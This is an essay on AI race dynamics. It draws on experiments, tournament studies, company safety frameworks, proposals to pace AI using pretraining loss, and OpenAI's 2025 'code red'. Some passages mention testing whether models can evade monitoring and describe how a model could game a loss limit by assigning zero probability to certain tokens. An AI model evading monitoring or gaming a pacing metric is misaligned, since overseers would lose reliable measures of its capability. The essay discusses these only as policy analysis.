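The finding in the paper's title is exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it after their predictions had failed. A researcher who checks many patterns will usually find one that looks convincing, so exploratory findings are more likely to be flukes than predicted ones.

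### How much being behind mattered

The exploratory analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players, from the second round on. It estimates the odds of an Unsafe move, which are the chance that a player chooses Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe. A coefficient of b multiplies those odds by e^b. The table gives these multipliers for the fullest model, along with the resulting probability of an Unsafe move for a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time.

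| Situation | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival just chose Unsafe, player chose Safe | 0.607 | 1.83 | 65% |
| One step ahead, both just chose Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 | 43% |
| One step ahead, only the rival just chose Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 | 48% |
| One step ahead, only the player just chose Unsafe | 0.170 | 1.19 | 54% |
| One step ahead, both just chose Unsafe | 0.205 | 1.23 | 55% |

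(The last three rows add up several coefficients from the model. These sums are small and may not differ from zero.)

The rival's last move has the clearest effect (p = 0.002). If that move made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about once in 500 tries. The evidence on position is weaker. The estimate of −0.296 only just passes the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.048), and if the model leaves out each player's first move, it shrinks to −0.238 and no longer passes (p = 0.113).

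The effect of position also depends on the player's previous move. After two Safe moves, a player who is ahead tends to stay Safe, while a player who is behind tends to switch to Unsafe. After playing Unsafe themselves, players who are ahead are, if anything, more likely than those behind to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler model that averages over these situations, the effect of a lead is slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero. The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* overstates these results.

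The rules make it hard to tell how being ahead affects players' choices. A player can gain on a rival only by choosing Unsafe when the rival chooses Safe, so anyone who is ahead must have chosen Unsafe more often than their rival. This is true of every outright winner, even those who eased off after taking the lead. Players who like the Unsafe move are therefore more likely to lead, which could hide a tendency among leaders to become more careful. Controlling for the first move removes some of this problem, but giving some players a head start at random would remove much more.

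The evidence for copying is similarly uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair of players its own baseline rate of Unsafe moves. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move raises a player's odds of making one by only about a third, and both this association and the one with position narrowly miss the 5% threshold (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064). Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were aggressive from the start, although copying could also be what made those pairs aggressive. Fernández Domingos and Han describe their results as associations rather than causal effects.

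They also simulated a population using four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The simulation roughly reproduces the differences between the three versions, though it fits best with a lot of random behaviour. None of the four strategies takes account of who is ahead, so the simulation supports copying as an explanation more than fear of falling behind.

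### Risk-taking in other contests

Better evidence on position comes from a card game. In *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016) had 400 students guess whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. Students could turn over 5 to 15 cards before each guess, and 100 cards in total in each block of the game. Turning over fewer cards per guess let them make more guesses but made each one less reliable, so the number of guesses measures how much risk a student took. Some students earned a fixed rate per point. Others competed in groups of five, with a higher rate for first place and a lower one for last. After the first block, students saw their group's strategies, its scores, both or neither.

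Competitive pay didn't make students bolder by itself. Competing students who saw no information about their rivals made about one guess fewer per block than students on the fixed rate, out of an average of 13, though this difference is only weakly significant. Those who saw some information made about one guess more. Among competing students who saw only scores, those further behind the leader made more guesses in the next block, by about half a guess per point. Brookins and colleagues controlled for each student's own luck and earlier risk-taking, so the remaining differences in the gap depended mostly on how well randomly assigned rivals had done. This comes much closer to testing whether being behind causes risk-taking. But only 40 competing students saw scores alone, and they also took more risk as they got further ahead of last place, which fear of falling behind can't explain.

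Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012) also found that players who trailed took more risk than the front runners, and more the further behind they were. Among professional athletes, this pattern held only near the top of the ranking. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and at World and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters must announce each weight before they try it, so the risk they intend to take can be measured whether or not the lift succeeds. Lifters in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, half the usual increase between attempts. Announcements fell again further down the ranking, and lifters below 17th place took no more risk than leaders did. Genakos and Pagliero point out that lifters further down are less likely to catch up. If AI developers behaved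 like weightlifters, the companies just behind the leader would take the biggest risks.

However, some evidence suggests that falling behind has little effect on risk-taking. *Leading-effect vs. risk-taking in dynamic tournaments* studied professional football ties played over two games, where chance decides which team has home advantage first. Teams that were behind took hardly any extra risk.

Whether a leader takes risks also depends on whether its gamble and its rival's tend to succeed or fail together. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) let two players choose between a safe and a risky strategy, and varied one player's lead and the correlation between the two risky outcomes. In theory both should affect the choice, and players mostly behaved as predicted. A leader can protect the lead by copying the rival's gamble if the outcomes are correlated, but not if they are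 independent. AI companies use similar methods, so a leader may have reason to match a rival's risky shortcut even while it is ahead.

These studies all measure risk-taking, but a company that falls behind can also work harder. Experiments on patent races, in which players pay to advance towards an invention, measure that effort. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known model of such races and found that the gap between competitors mostly didn't affect investment as predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* gave some players a head start and found that effort was highest when players were tied, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Close competition may therefore lead a company to spend more without making it less careful, and a company that has fallen behind may take more risks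 while investing less.

### War games with AI companies

In a war game, people with relevant experience act out a crisis. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI developers that all want to build radically transformative AI. The facilitators describe recurring patterns, but every session starts from a race, so the patterns can't show how players would behave without one.

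Other games fix in advance what an experimenter would want to measure. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing a misaligned AI in a game based on the AI 2027 scenario. Capabilities in that game advance at the pace the scenario forecasts, so it is a poor test of whether a company speeds up when it falls behind. In an exercise designed by the investment firm Lux Capital, players acted as heads of AI companies or as government bodies trying to reach technical milestones before China, according to the Aerospace Corporation, which co-hosted the event. The rules had therefore already defined being ahead as reaching those milestones first.

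*AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* replaces the people with language models. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, and so on. The companies compete for computing power, capital and influence, so there is more than one measure of who is ahead. Researchers can run the simulation as often as they like, but language models may be poor substitutes for managers. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading models played Fernández Domingos and Han's race and followed more extreme strategies than people did.

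### What carries over to AI companies

The finding about copying may be the hardest to apply to AI companies, even though it has the best statistical support. After every round, players saw whether their rival had chosen Unsafe. A company sees its rival's launch date, but it usually can't see which tests the rival skipped. It could still copy a weaker published safety framework, or an early release that it assumes was careless.

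Players in the race game also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI company that causes a disaster harms many people outside it. This difference should make companies less careful than the players were, unless regulation or fear for their reputation holds them back. Losing the game was completely safe. At a 90% maximum risk, the best of the four simulated strategies is to start with Safe and then copy the rival, because it leaves the player half a step behind an Unsafe rival and out of danger. A real company that falls behind can still be harmed if a rival's AI causes a catastrophe, so it has less reason to let the rival win.

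The players also knew the exact size of the risk, and the screen called the dangerous move "UNSAFE". In a company, people can disagree about whether a shortcut is dangerous, which makes it easier to take one without feeling reckless. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so nobody can tell how many of the Unsafe moves came from competition and how many from the higher pay in each round.

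The largest limitation of these experiments for comparing capability, deployment share, price and revenue is that a single ranking decided the prize, so a player couldn't be first in capability and last in revenue. Brookins and colleagues came closest to varying the measure when they showed some students scores and others strategies, but every student still competed on a single score.

### An experiment with four scoreboards

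The missing experiment would put each player in charge of an imaginary AI company. In every round, players would divide a budget between capability research, safety testing and serving customers, then set a price and a release date. They would see their separate ranks for capability, deployment share, cost per token and revenue. The researcher would vary these ranks independently and at random, so a player might be ahead on capability but behind on revenue.

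Four scoreboards with two possible positions each give 16 combinations, and every player's choices would help estimate the effect of all four ranks. By the standard formula, the experiment would need about 770 players making one decision each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in skipped tests from 50% to 60%.

The ranks should also be true, since players who suspect a trick may stop behaving naturally. The researcher could compare each player with randomly chosen earlier players, using a different group for each measure. A player's rank would then be true but would depend partly on which earlier players were chosen, and the researcher could isolate the part due to chance.

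If the prize went to the most capable player, players would watch capability because of the rules. To avoid this, one version of the experiment could pick the winning measure at random at the end, with equal chances for all four. If players still reacted most to their capability rank, the rules couldn't explain it. Another version could reward only revenue and test whether players still chased capability.

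A disaster should cost every player money and also reduce a donation to charity, so that some of the harm falls on outsiders. Some players should have no rivals. The researcher should record release dates and safety tests separately, to distinguish racing pressure from corner-cutting. Experiments with students could show whether some scoreboards influence players more than others. To learn which ones AI companies respond to, the researcher would also have to recruit people who decide on releases at those companies.

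## What AI companies say they are competing on

The people who decide on releases at AI companies have not taken part in any such experiment, but they do explain themselves in safety frameworks and essays, and since November 2026 they have also published some figures from their training runs. A company has reasons to slant what it publishes. Competing on safety sounds better than competing on revenue, and a company that wants looser rules can point to a reckless rival to justify them. A statement is therefore stronger evidence when it goes against the company's interests, for instance by limiting what the company can do later, admitting a fault or giving a rival useful information.

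### Exceptions for rivals in safety frameworks

Companies word their safety frameworks carefully because outsiders can hold them to what they wrote. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company can change its framework if it publishes its reasons. Several frameworks have allowed a company to do less on safety because of its rivals.

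| Policy | Trigger | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A rival's weak safeguards: it develops or releases a high-risk model without protections comparable to OpenAI's | Weaken its own safeguards against the same kind of risk |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024 to February 2026) | A rival's capability and weak safeguards together: it reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous level without equivalent protections | Lower the safeguards it requires of itself |
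| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026 revision) | Anthropic's own position: it isn't leading the race | Keep developing without a promised delay |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Weak safeguards across the industry | Hold back from adopting its own planned protections |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Capability that people can already get elsewhere | Continue with a model it would otherwise have to stop |

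OpenAI's exception rests on marginal risk, the harm that one more model adds when others already exist. Somebody planning a cyberattack will pick whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If a rival already offers a capable model with weak safeguards, strong safeguards at OpenAI may prevent few attacks. This reasoning works fairly well for misuse but badly for accidents, because if OpenAI lost control of its own model, the damage would add to any harm a rival's model did.

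OpenAI also attached four conditions. It has to confirm rigorously that the rival's system exists, announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition matters most for racing. If two companies both had this clause, the first could lower its safeguards to just above the second's, but the second would then have the weaker safeguards and no grounds to lower its own.

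Google DeepMind's wording has no such floor. The company presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry because, it said, they protect society only if every relevant developer provides something similar. It added that its own adoption might depend on what the others did. If every developer took this position, they might all adopt the protections or all wait for one another. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same two outcomes when the danger is moderate, and which one occurs depends on the developers' expectations.

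Meta's framework has no explicit exception for competition. Meta would halt development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning one that people couldn't cause with existing tools. Once a rival releases an equally dangerous model, Meta's model no longer meets that condition, so the rule is strictest for the company with the most capable model and looser for those behind it.

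Anthropic has loosened its safety policy in steps. The 2023 version let it relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could relax them if a competitor was close to a dangerous capability without matching safeguards, but it promised to then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Both versions committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models.

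The February 2026 revision removed that commitment. Anthropic instead promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were advancing rapidly.

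The earlier exception depended on a rival behaving badly, whereas the new promise depends on Anthropic's rank. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some support for this, because in it only a leader can take precautions without losing, and a bigger lead lets it take more. But Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the company is leading, and two credible indexes can rank different companies first. A company a point or two behind on one of them could conclude in good faith that it doesn't have to delay.

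None of the five policies lets a company test less because of deployment share, cost per token or revenue. That is weak evidence that companies ignore these measures, since no company would publish a safety policy that let it skip a test because sales were slipping. The clauses are better evidence that companies think the public will accept a rival's capability or carelessness as an excuse.

### Leading in order to set an example

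Anthropic also argues that a company that worries about AI should want to be ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, which makes the dangers of AI more acute. He says Anthropic's response was to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety too.

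Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how Anthropic's practices are supposed to spread to other companies. Those companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices also attract talented staff, which gives rivals a reason to copy those practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

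According to Amodei, this works better for the leading company, but a company that isn't leading can still pull the others along with less force. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". This concession deserves more weight than the rest of his argument, because it is the main thing critics hold against Anthropic. He also has a financial interest in the argument as a chief executive, since the course he argues for is also the one that earns the most money.

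Amodei doesn't specify what the leading company has to lead in, and the balance of benefit and harm depends on it. Recruits may want to work on the best model, but they also care about a company's reputation and pay. Customers give a company influence through revenue. The capability lead is mostly what speeds up the field, because it gives rivals a better model to match. A company might therefore get much of the influence from its customers and reputation while keeping its models slightly behind the best.

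In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, former Anthropic employee Zarkesh (2026) recounts that the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) as desirable. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team before quitting in the late summer of 2026.

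In the letter, Zarkesh describes Anthropic's leaders as sincere and altruistic, and sees this as the source of the problem. People who believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case anyone had to make for a decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

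The letter gives two examples of safety policies abandoned under competitive pressure, each involving a different measure of being ahead. The first is the removal of the commitment to pause, which concerned the capability lead. The second is Anthropic's reversal of its decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't keep customers' data. Keeping the data would presumably make misuse easier to investigate, but zero retention appeals to businesses with confidential material, so the pressure came from customers and revenue.

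Both changes are public, but the motive is Zarkesh's interpretation. Anthropic could have had other reasons, and even an early employee doesn't see every decision. People who leave a company may also want to believe they were right to go. But Zarkesh probably isn't trying to get back at Anthropic, having also given the company "a great deal of credit" for recent sacrifices, including admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capability researchers to safety.

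Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's case for leading rests partly on the belief that others can't be trusted to lead, so the more charitably it views OpenAI, the weaker its case for speed becomes. This gives Anthropic an incentive to keep a low opinion of OpenAI, which makes cooperation harder. A company that expects its rivals to be careless will also more readily conclude that an exception in its safety framework applies.

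Amodei answers part of this in the second essay, insisting that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Amodei also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to make choices in line with its mission. This claim is hard to weigh without knowing what Anthropic would have earned otherwise. It could also be entirely true without contradicting Zarkesh, because a company can give up a commercial lead without giving up a capability lead, for example by turning away customers while still training the strongest model it can.

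In the same essay, Amodei also gives a reason to hurry. He rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This concern is about which countries lead in AI capability. A company that shares it can be unworried about losing customers to OpenAI and still feel it has to keep its models well ahead of China's.

The race-to-the-top theory predicts that rivals will copy costly safety practices, which outsiders can check. One case fits this prediction well, and it suggests that the company setting the example need not be the one that thinks of itself as the safest. OpenAI published its training progress on November 22, 2026. On November 30 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called on Anthropic to do the same, and four days later it did. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote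 that Anthropic was "responding in kind".

### What companies keep from each other

The information a company hides from its rivals can reveal more about what it is competing on than its essays do. In autumn 2026, evaluators at METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's explanation was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

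Anthropic was protecting its capability lead here, specifically the methods and speed of its research. OpenAI treated similar information as sensitive. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the company's training progress public in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and acknowledges there that the post gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Zarkesh says such figures are among the most closely guarded information at any leading laboratory.

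Companies are much more open about the other measures. They have to publish prices to sell anything, and they like to announce revenue and user counts when these are good. Secrecy is therefore a biased guide to what they are competing on. Their secrecy about research does show that they expect rivals to gain from knowing how it works, but not that a company releases a model sooner when it learns that a rival's research is going well.

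Companies can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings. METR could state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, which limits how much Anthropic could conceal, but readers still can't judge that evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, who had no inside information but suspected that the unredacted assessment already contained Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's figures. If he was right, Anthropic decided in early November that the numbers were too useful to competitors to publish, then published at least some of them a month later, after OpenAI had published its own.

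### The measure companies propose for slowing down

Several companies now say that they want pacing, which requires some measure of how far AI has advanced. OpenAI's candidate is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Researchers then test it on text that it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the text before it)

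Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice between two tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In perplexity, assuming natural logarithms, that is a fall from 2.7 to 2.5 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is about 2, but doesn't know what they will be.

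Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly arise because models get better at prediction, so developers can use loss to anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

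How soon such a limit would matter depends on how fast loss is falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. From 2022 until February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

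The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. gw adds that the bend in the graph coincides with a model that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, brought together two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed a problem and then quickly used up a backlog of ideas and computing power. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

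METR finds no acceleration in model capabilities to match the acceleration in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index bends when the loss curve does, although METR would have expected them to. METR puts the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss hardly moves.

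Kaplan's main objection to a limit on loss starts from the same gap. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterward through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes Kaplan's comparison, which combines OpenAI's loss figures with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

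| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their loss is practically equal. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, that is about nineteen months of progress that a limit on loss would not have prevented. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

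Kaplan expects that a limit would also lead developers to build smaller pretrained models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Lorica (2026) raises the same problem in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and adds that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Pachocki had anticipated part of this objection. The post lists advances outside pretraining as one of four difficulties with the proposal, and the limits would use "other measurements" besides loss. Kaplan's figures are a strong case against a limit on loss alone, but OpenAI hadn't quite proposed that. The figures also come mostly from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving and reinforcement learning was new. A limit on pretraining would hold back more progress when pretraining is improving quickly, as it was in 2026.

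Kaplan supports sharing loss data but wants three other measures for pacing: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the figures.

### Who would gain from each limit

Zarkesh warns that every laboratory's preferred rule will partly reflect its commercial interests, and that OpenAI may believe a limit on loss would favour it. Such a limit could favour OpenAI because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 1.8 on a word, one that splits the word into two tokens averages 0.9 per token, while one that splits it into three averages 0.6 and looks better even though its predictions are no better.

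A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic appear much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day of the proposal. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens wasn't hard. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the difference. The bias looks more accidental than deliberate, since OpenAI would have known that Anthropic's researchers would spot it at once.

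Larsen, Lifland and Westover, of the AI Futures Project, have no model to sell. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which companies stop training models with lower loss for at least a few months. They think it would help, though less than other methods would, and they raise three problems:

- **Gaming.** A very capable model could avoid the letter Z altogether. If it gave every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its measured loss would be infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.
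- **Later training.** Today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.
- **Stored progress.** Companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held. If it ended, or somebody stole the methods, capability could jump.

Larsen and colleagues would add limits on research into better pretraining, and they want a neutral third party to judge compliance. They therefore share much of Kaplan's technical criticism, which suggests that the criticism doesn't just reflect Anthropic's self-interest. Unlike Kaplan, though, they conclude that companies should adopt a limit on loss anyway.

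Kaplan's alternative doesn't obviously favour Anthropic. Anthropic's best model was at or near the top of the Epoch index in November 2026, so a ceiling on that score would have restricted the company at least as early as its rivals. The measure of research speed is more awkward for Anthropic, because a month before Kaplan proposed it, the company had redacted most of what METR learned about research speed. Auditors could verify such a figure without publishing it, but other companies would then have to trust the auditors, and Anthropic could keep its advantage private.

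OpenAI and Anthropic both want to limit capability, and neither proposes a ceiling on users, price or revenue. This is weak evidence of what they compete on, because the danger they want to control comes from what models can do. Their proposals are better evidence of what they hope to keep. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would provide more time without requiring the companies to give up "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

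That would be true if everyone slowed by the same proportion, but a fixed ceiling stops the leaders first and lets everyone below continue until they reach it. In December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, so a ceiling that stopped American companies for longer than that could eliminate their lead unless Chinese developers accepted it too. Amodei's plan deals with this by seeking a safety agreement with China while keeping the export controls on chips.

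## What companies did when a rival overtook them

A company that falls behind has to decide which projects get its engineers and which launch dates to change. These decisions cost money, so they are harder to slant than an essay or a safety framework. But the measures of being ahead tend to rise and fall together, so it is often unclear which one the managers reacted to.

### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

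Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Thirteen days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Fox Business reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* that Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on industry benchmarks, though TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* still put Anthropic first in coding. Most of the other figures in the table come from *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) and *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026), a study of phone apps.

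| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Behind Gemini 3 on many tests | Ahead on many tests | Ahead in coding |
| Users | Over 800 million a week | 650 million a month, up from 450 million in July | About 2.5 million a day on phones |
| Website visits in November | 5.84 billion, down from about 6 billion | 1.35 billion, up 14.3% | No figure |
| Share of the business market | 27% | 21% | 40% |
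| Revenue | Nearly $10 billion forecast from ChatGPT for 2025 | Over $260 billion a year from advertising, very little from Gemini | About $9 billion in 2025 |

OpenAI disputes the business market shares, which come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Price seems to have played little part. OpenAI charged slightly more for its next model, GPT-5.2, than for the previous one. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that running the same set of tests cost $1,294 on GPT-5.2, $1,201 on Gemini 3 Pro and $1,498 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

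"We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote, according to *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). He wanted the chatbot to become faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. For eight weeks, staff would concentrate on ChatGPT and the models behind it, and OpenAI would delay work on advertising, an expanded shopping service and, to a lesser extent, AI agents. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) adds that the pause covered side projects such as the video generator Sora.

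### Users, revenue or test scores

The postponements suggest that OpenAI put usage ahead of near-term revenue. Kahn and colleagues write that OpenAI was counting on advertising and shopping as major sources of income to help it break even by 2030. Schechner and colleagues report that the company tracked daily active users on internal dashboards, and they interpret the memo as a choice of mass popularity over research.

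But OpenAI didn't give up much. It hadn't introduced advertising yet, the delay was for eight weeks, and it was testing ads in ChatGPT by the time Cohen and colleagues wrote their study in 2026. They estimate that more than 90% of ChatGPT's phone users never pay. Advertising is an obvious way to earn money from those users, but only if they stay. So OpenAI delayed some income to protect usage that it hoped would bring in more later.

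A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that the main threat to OpenAI was losing its lead in capability. If Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, this person argued, OpenAI would lose the developers who pay to build on its models. If Google then gave Gemini away, OpenAI could lose its subscribers too. Later evidence supports rumours that OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had failed to produce better models. Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that Altman admitted to Time in August 2026 that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining.

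The memo supports both readings. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that, according to the memo, OpenAI should be at the top of leaderboards like LM Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. A high rank there partly reflects ability and partly popularity.

The timing is more informative. Gemini had been gaining users since at least July, but the alarm came within two weeks of Gemini 3's release. The remedies don't settle the question, because OpenAI could make ChatGPT faster in eight weeks but probably couldn't repair its pretraining. Keegan reports in *Altman: Gemini 3 had less of an impact than we had feared* that Altman later told CNBC that Gemini 3 had "less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared", presumably meaning usage rather than test scores. Losing the capability lead most likely set off the alarm,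 and OpenAI probably cared about the lead mainly because it expected to lose users and revenue with it.

### Whether the alarm moved GPT-5.2's launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, ten days after the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had worked on it for many months and that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for launching that week. Executives also said that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5.2 is frontier only for the frontier*, mentions one tester who had access from November 25, six days before the memo.

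OpenAI may still have moved the launch forward. The Verge's sources, quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, said that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it to December 9 because of pressure from competitors. An executive has an obvious reason to deny a rush, and the anonymous sources may have known only one of several plans. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* notes that OpenAI's dates often shift because of development problems, a shortage of servers or rivals' announcements. If The Verge was right, OpenAI released the model at most 20 days earlier than planned.

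Some employees asked for more time to improve the model, according to TechCrunch, and The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled them. Neither report mentions unfinished safety tests. Mowshowitz points out that the employees who objected could have been three people out of 25. The disagreement also shows that falling behind gives a company a reason to wait as well as a reason to hurry, since a disappointing model would confirm that it had lost its lead.

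GPT-5.2 did little of what the memo had asked for. Users complained to Mowshowitz that it was slow and unpleasant to talk to, and he couldn't find it on LM Arena's text leaderboard. It was better at hard professional work. On OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two models tied at 73 on Artificial Analysis' independent index. These strengths are consistent with OpenAI having designed the model before the alarm and perhaps launched it early in response.

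### Safety work on GPT-5.2

OpenAI published more safety information about GPT-5.2 than it had about GPT-5.1 a month earlier. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports three groups of tests, covering forbidden content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) and images. It relies on "near-final" versions of the model to rule out the highest levels of hacking and AI-research ability, and gives no scores.

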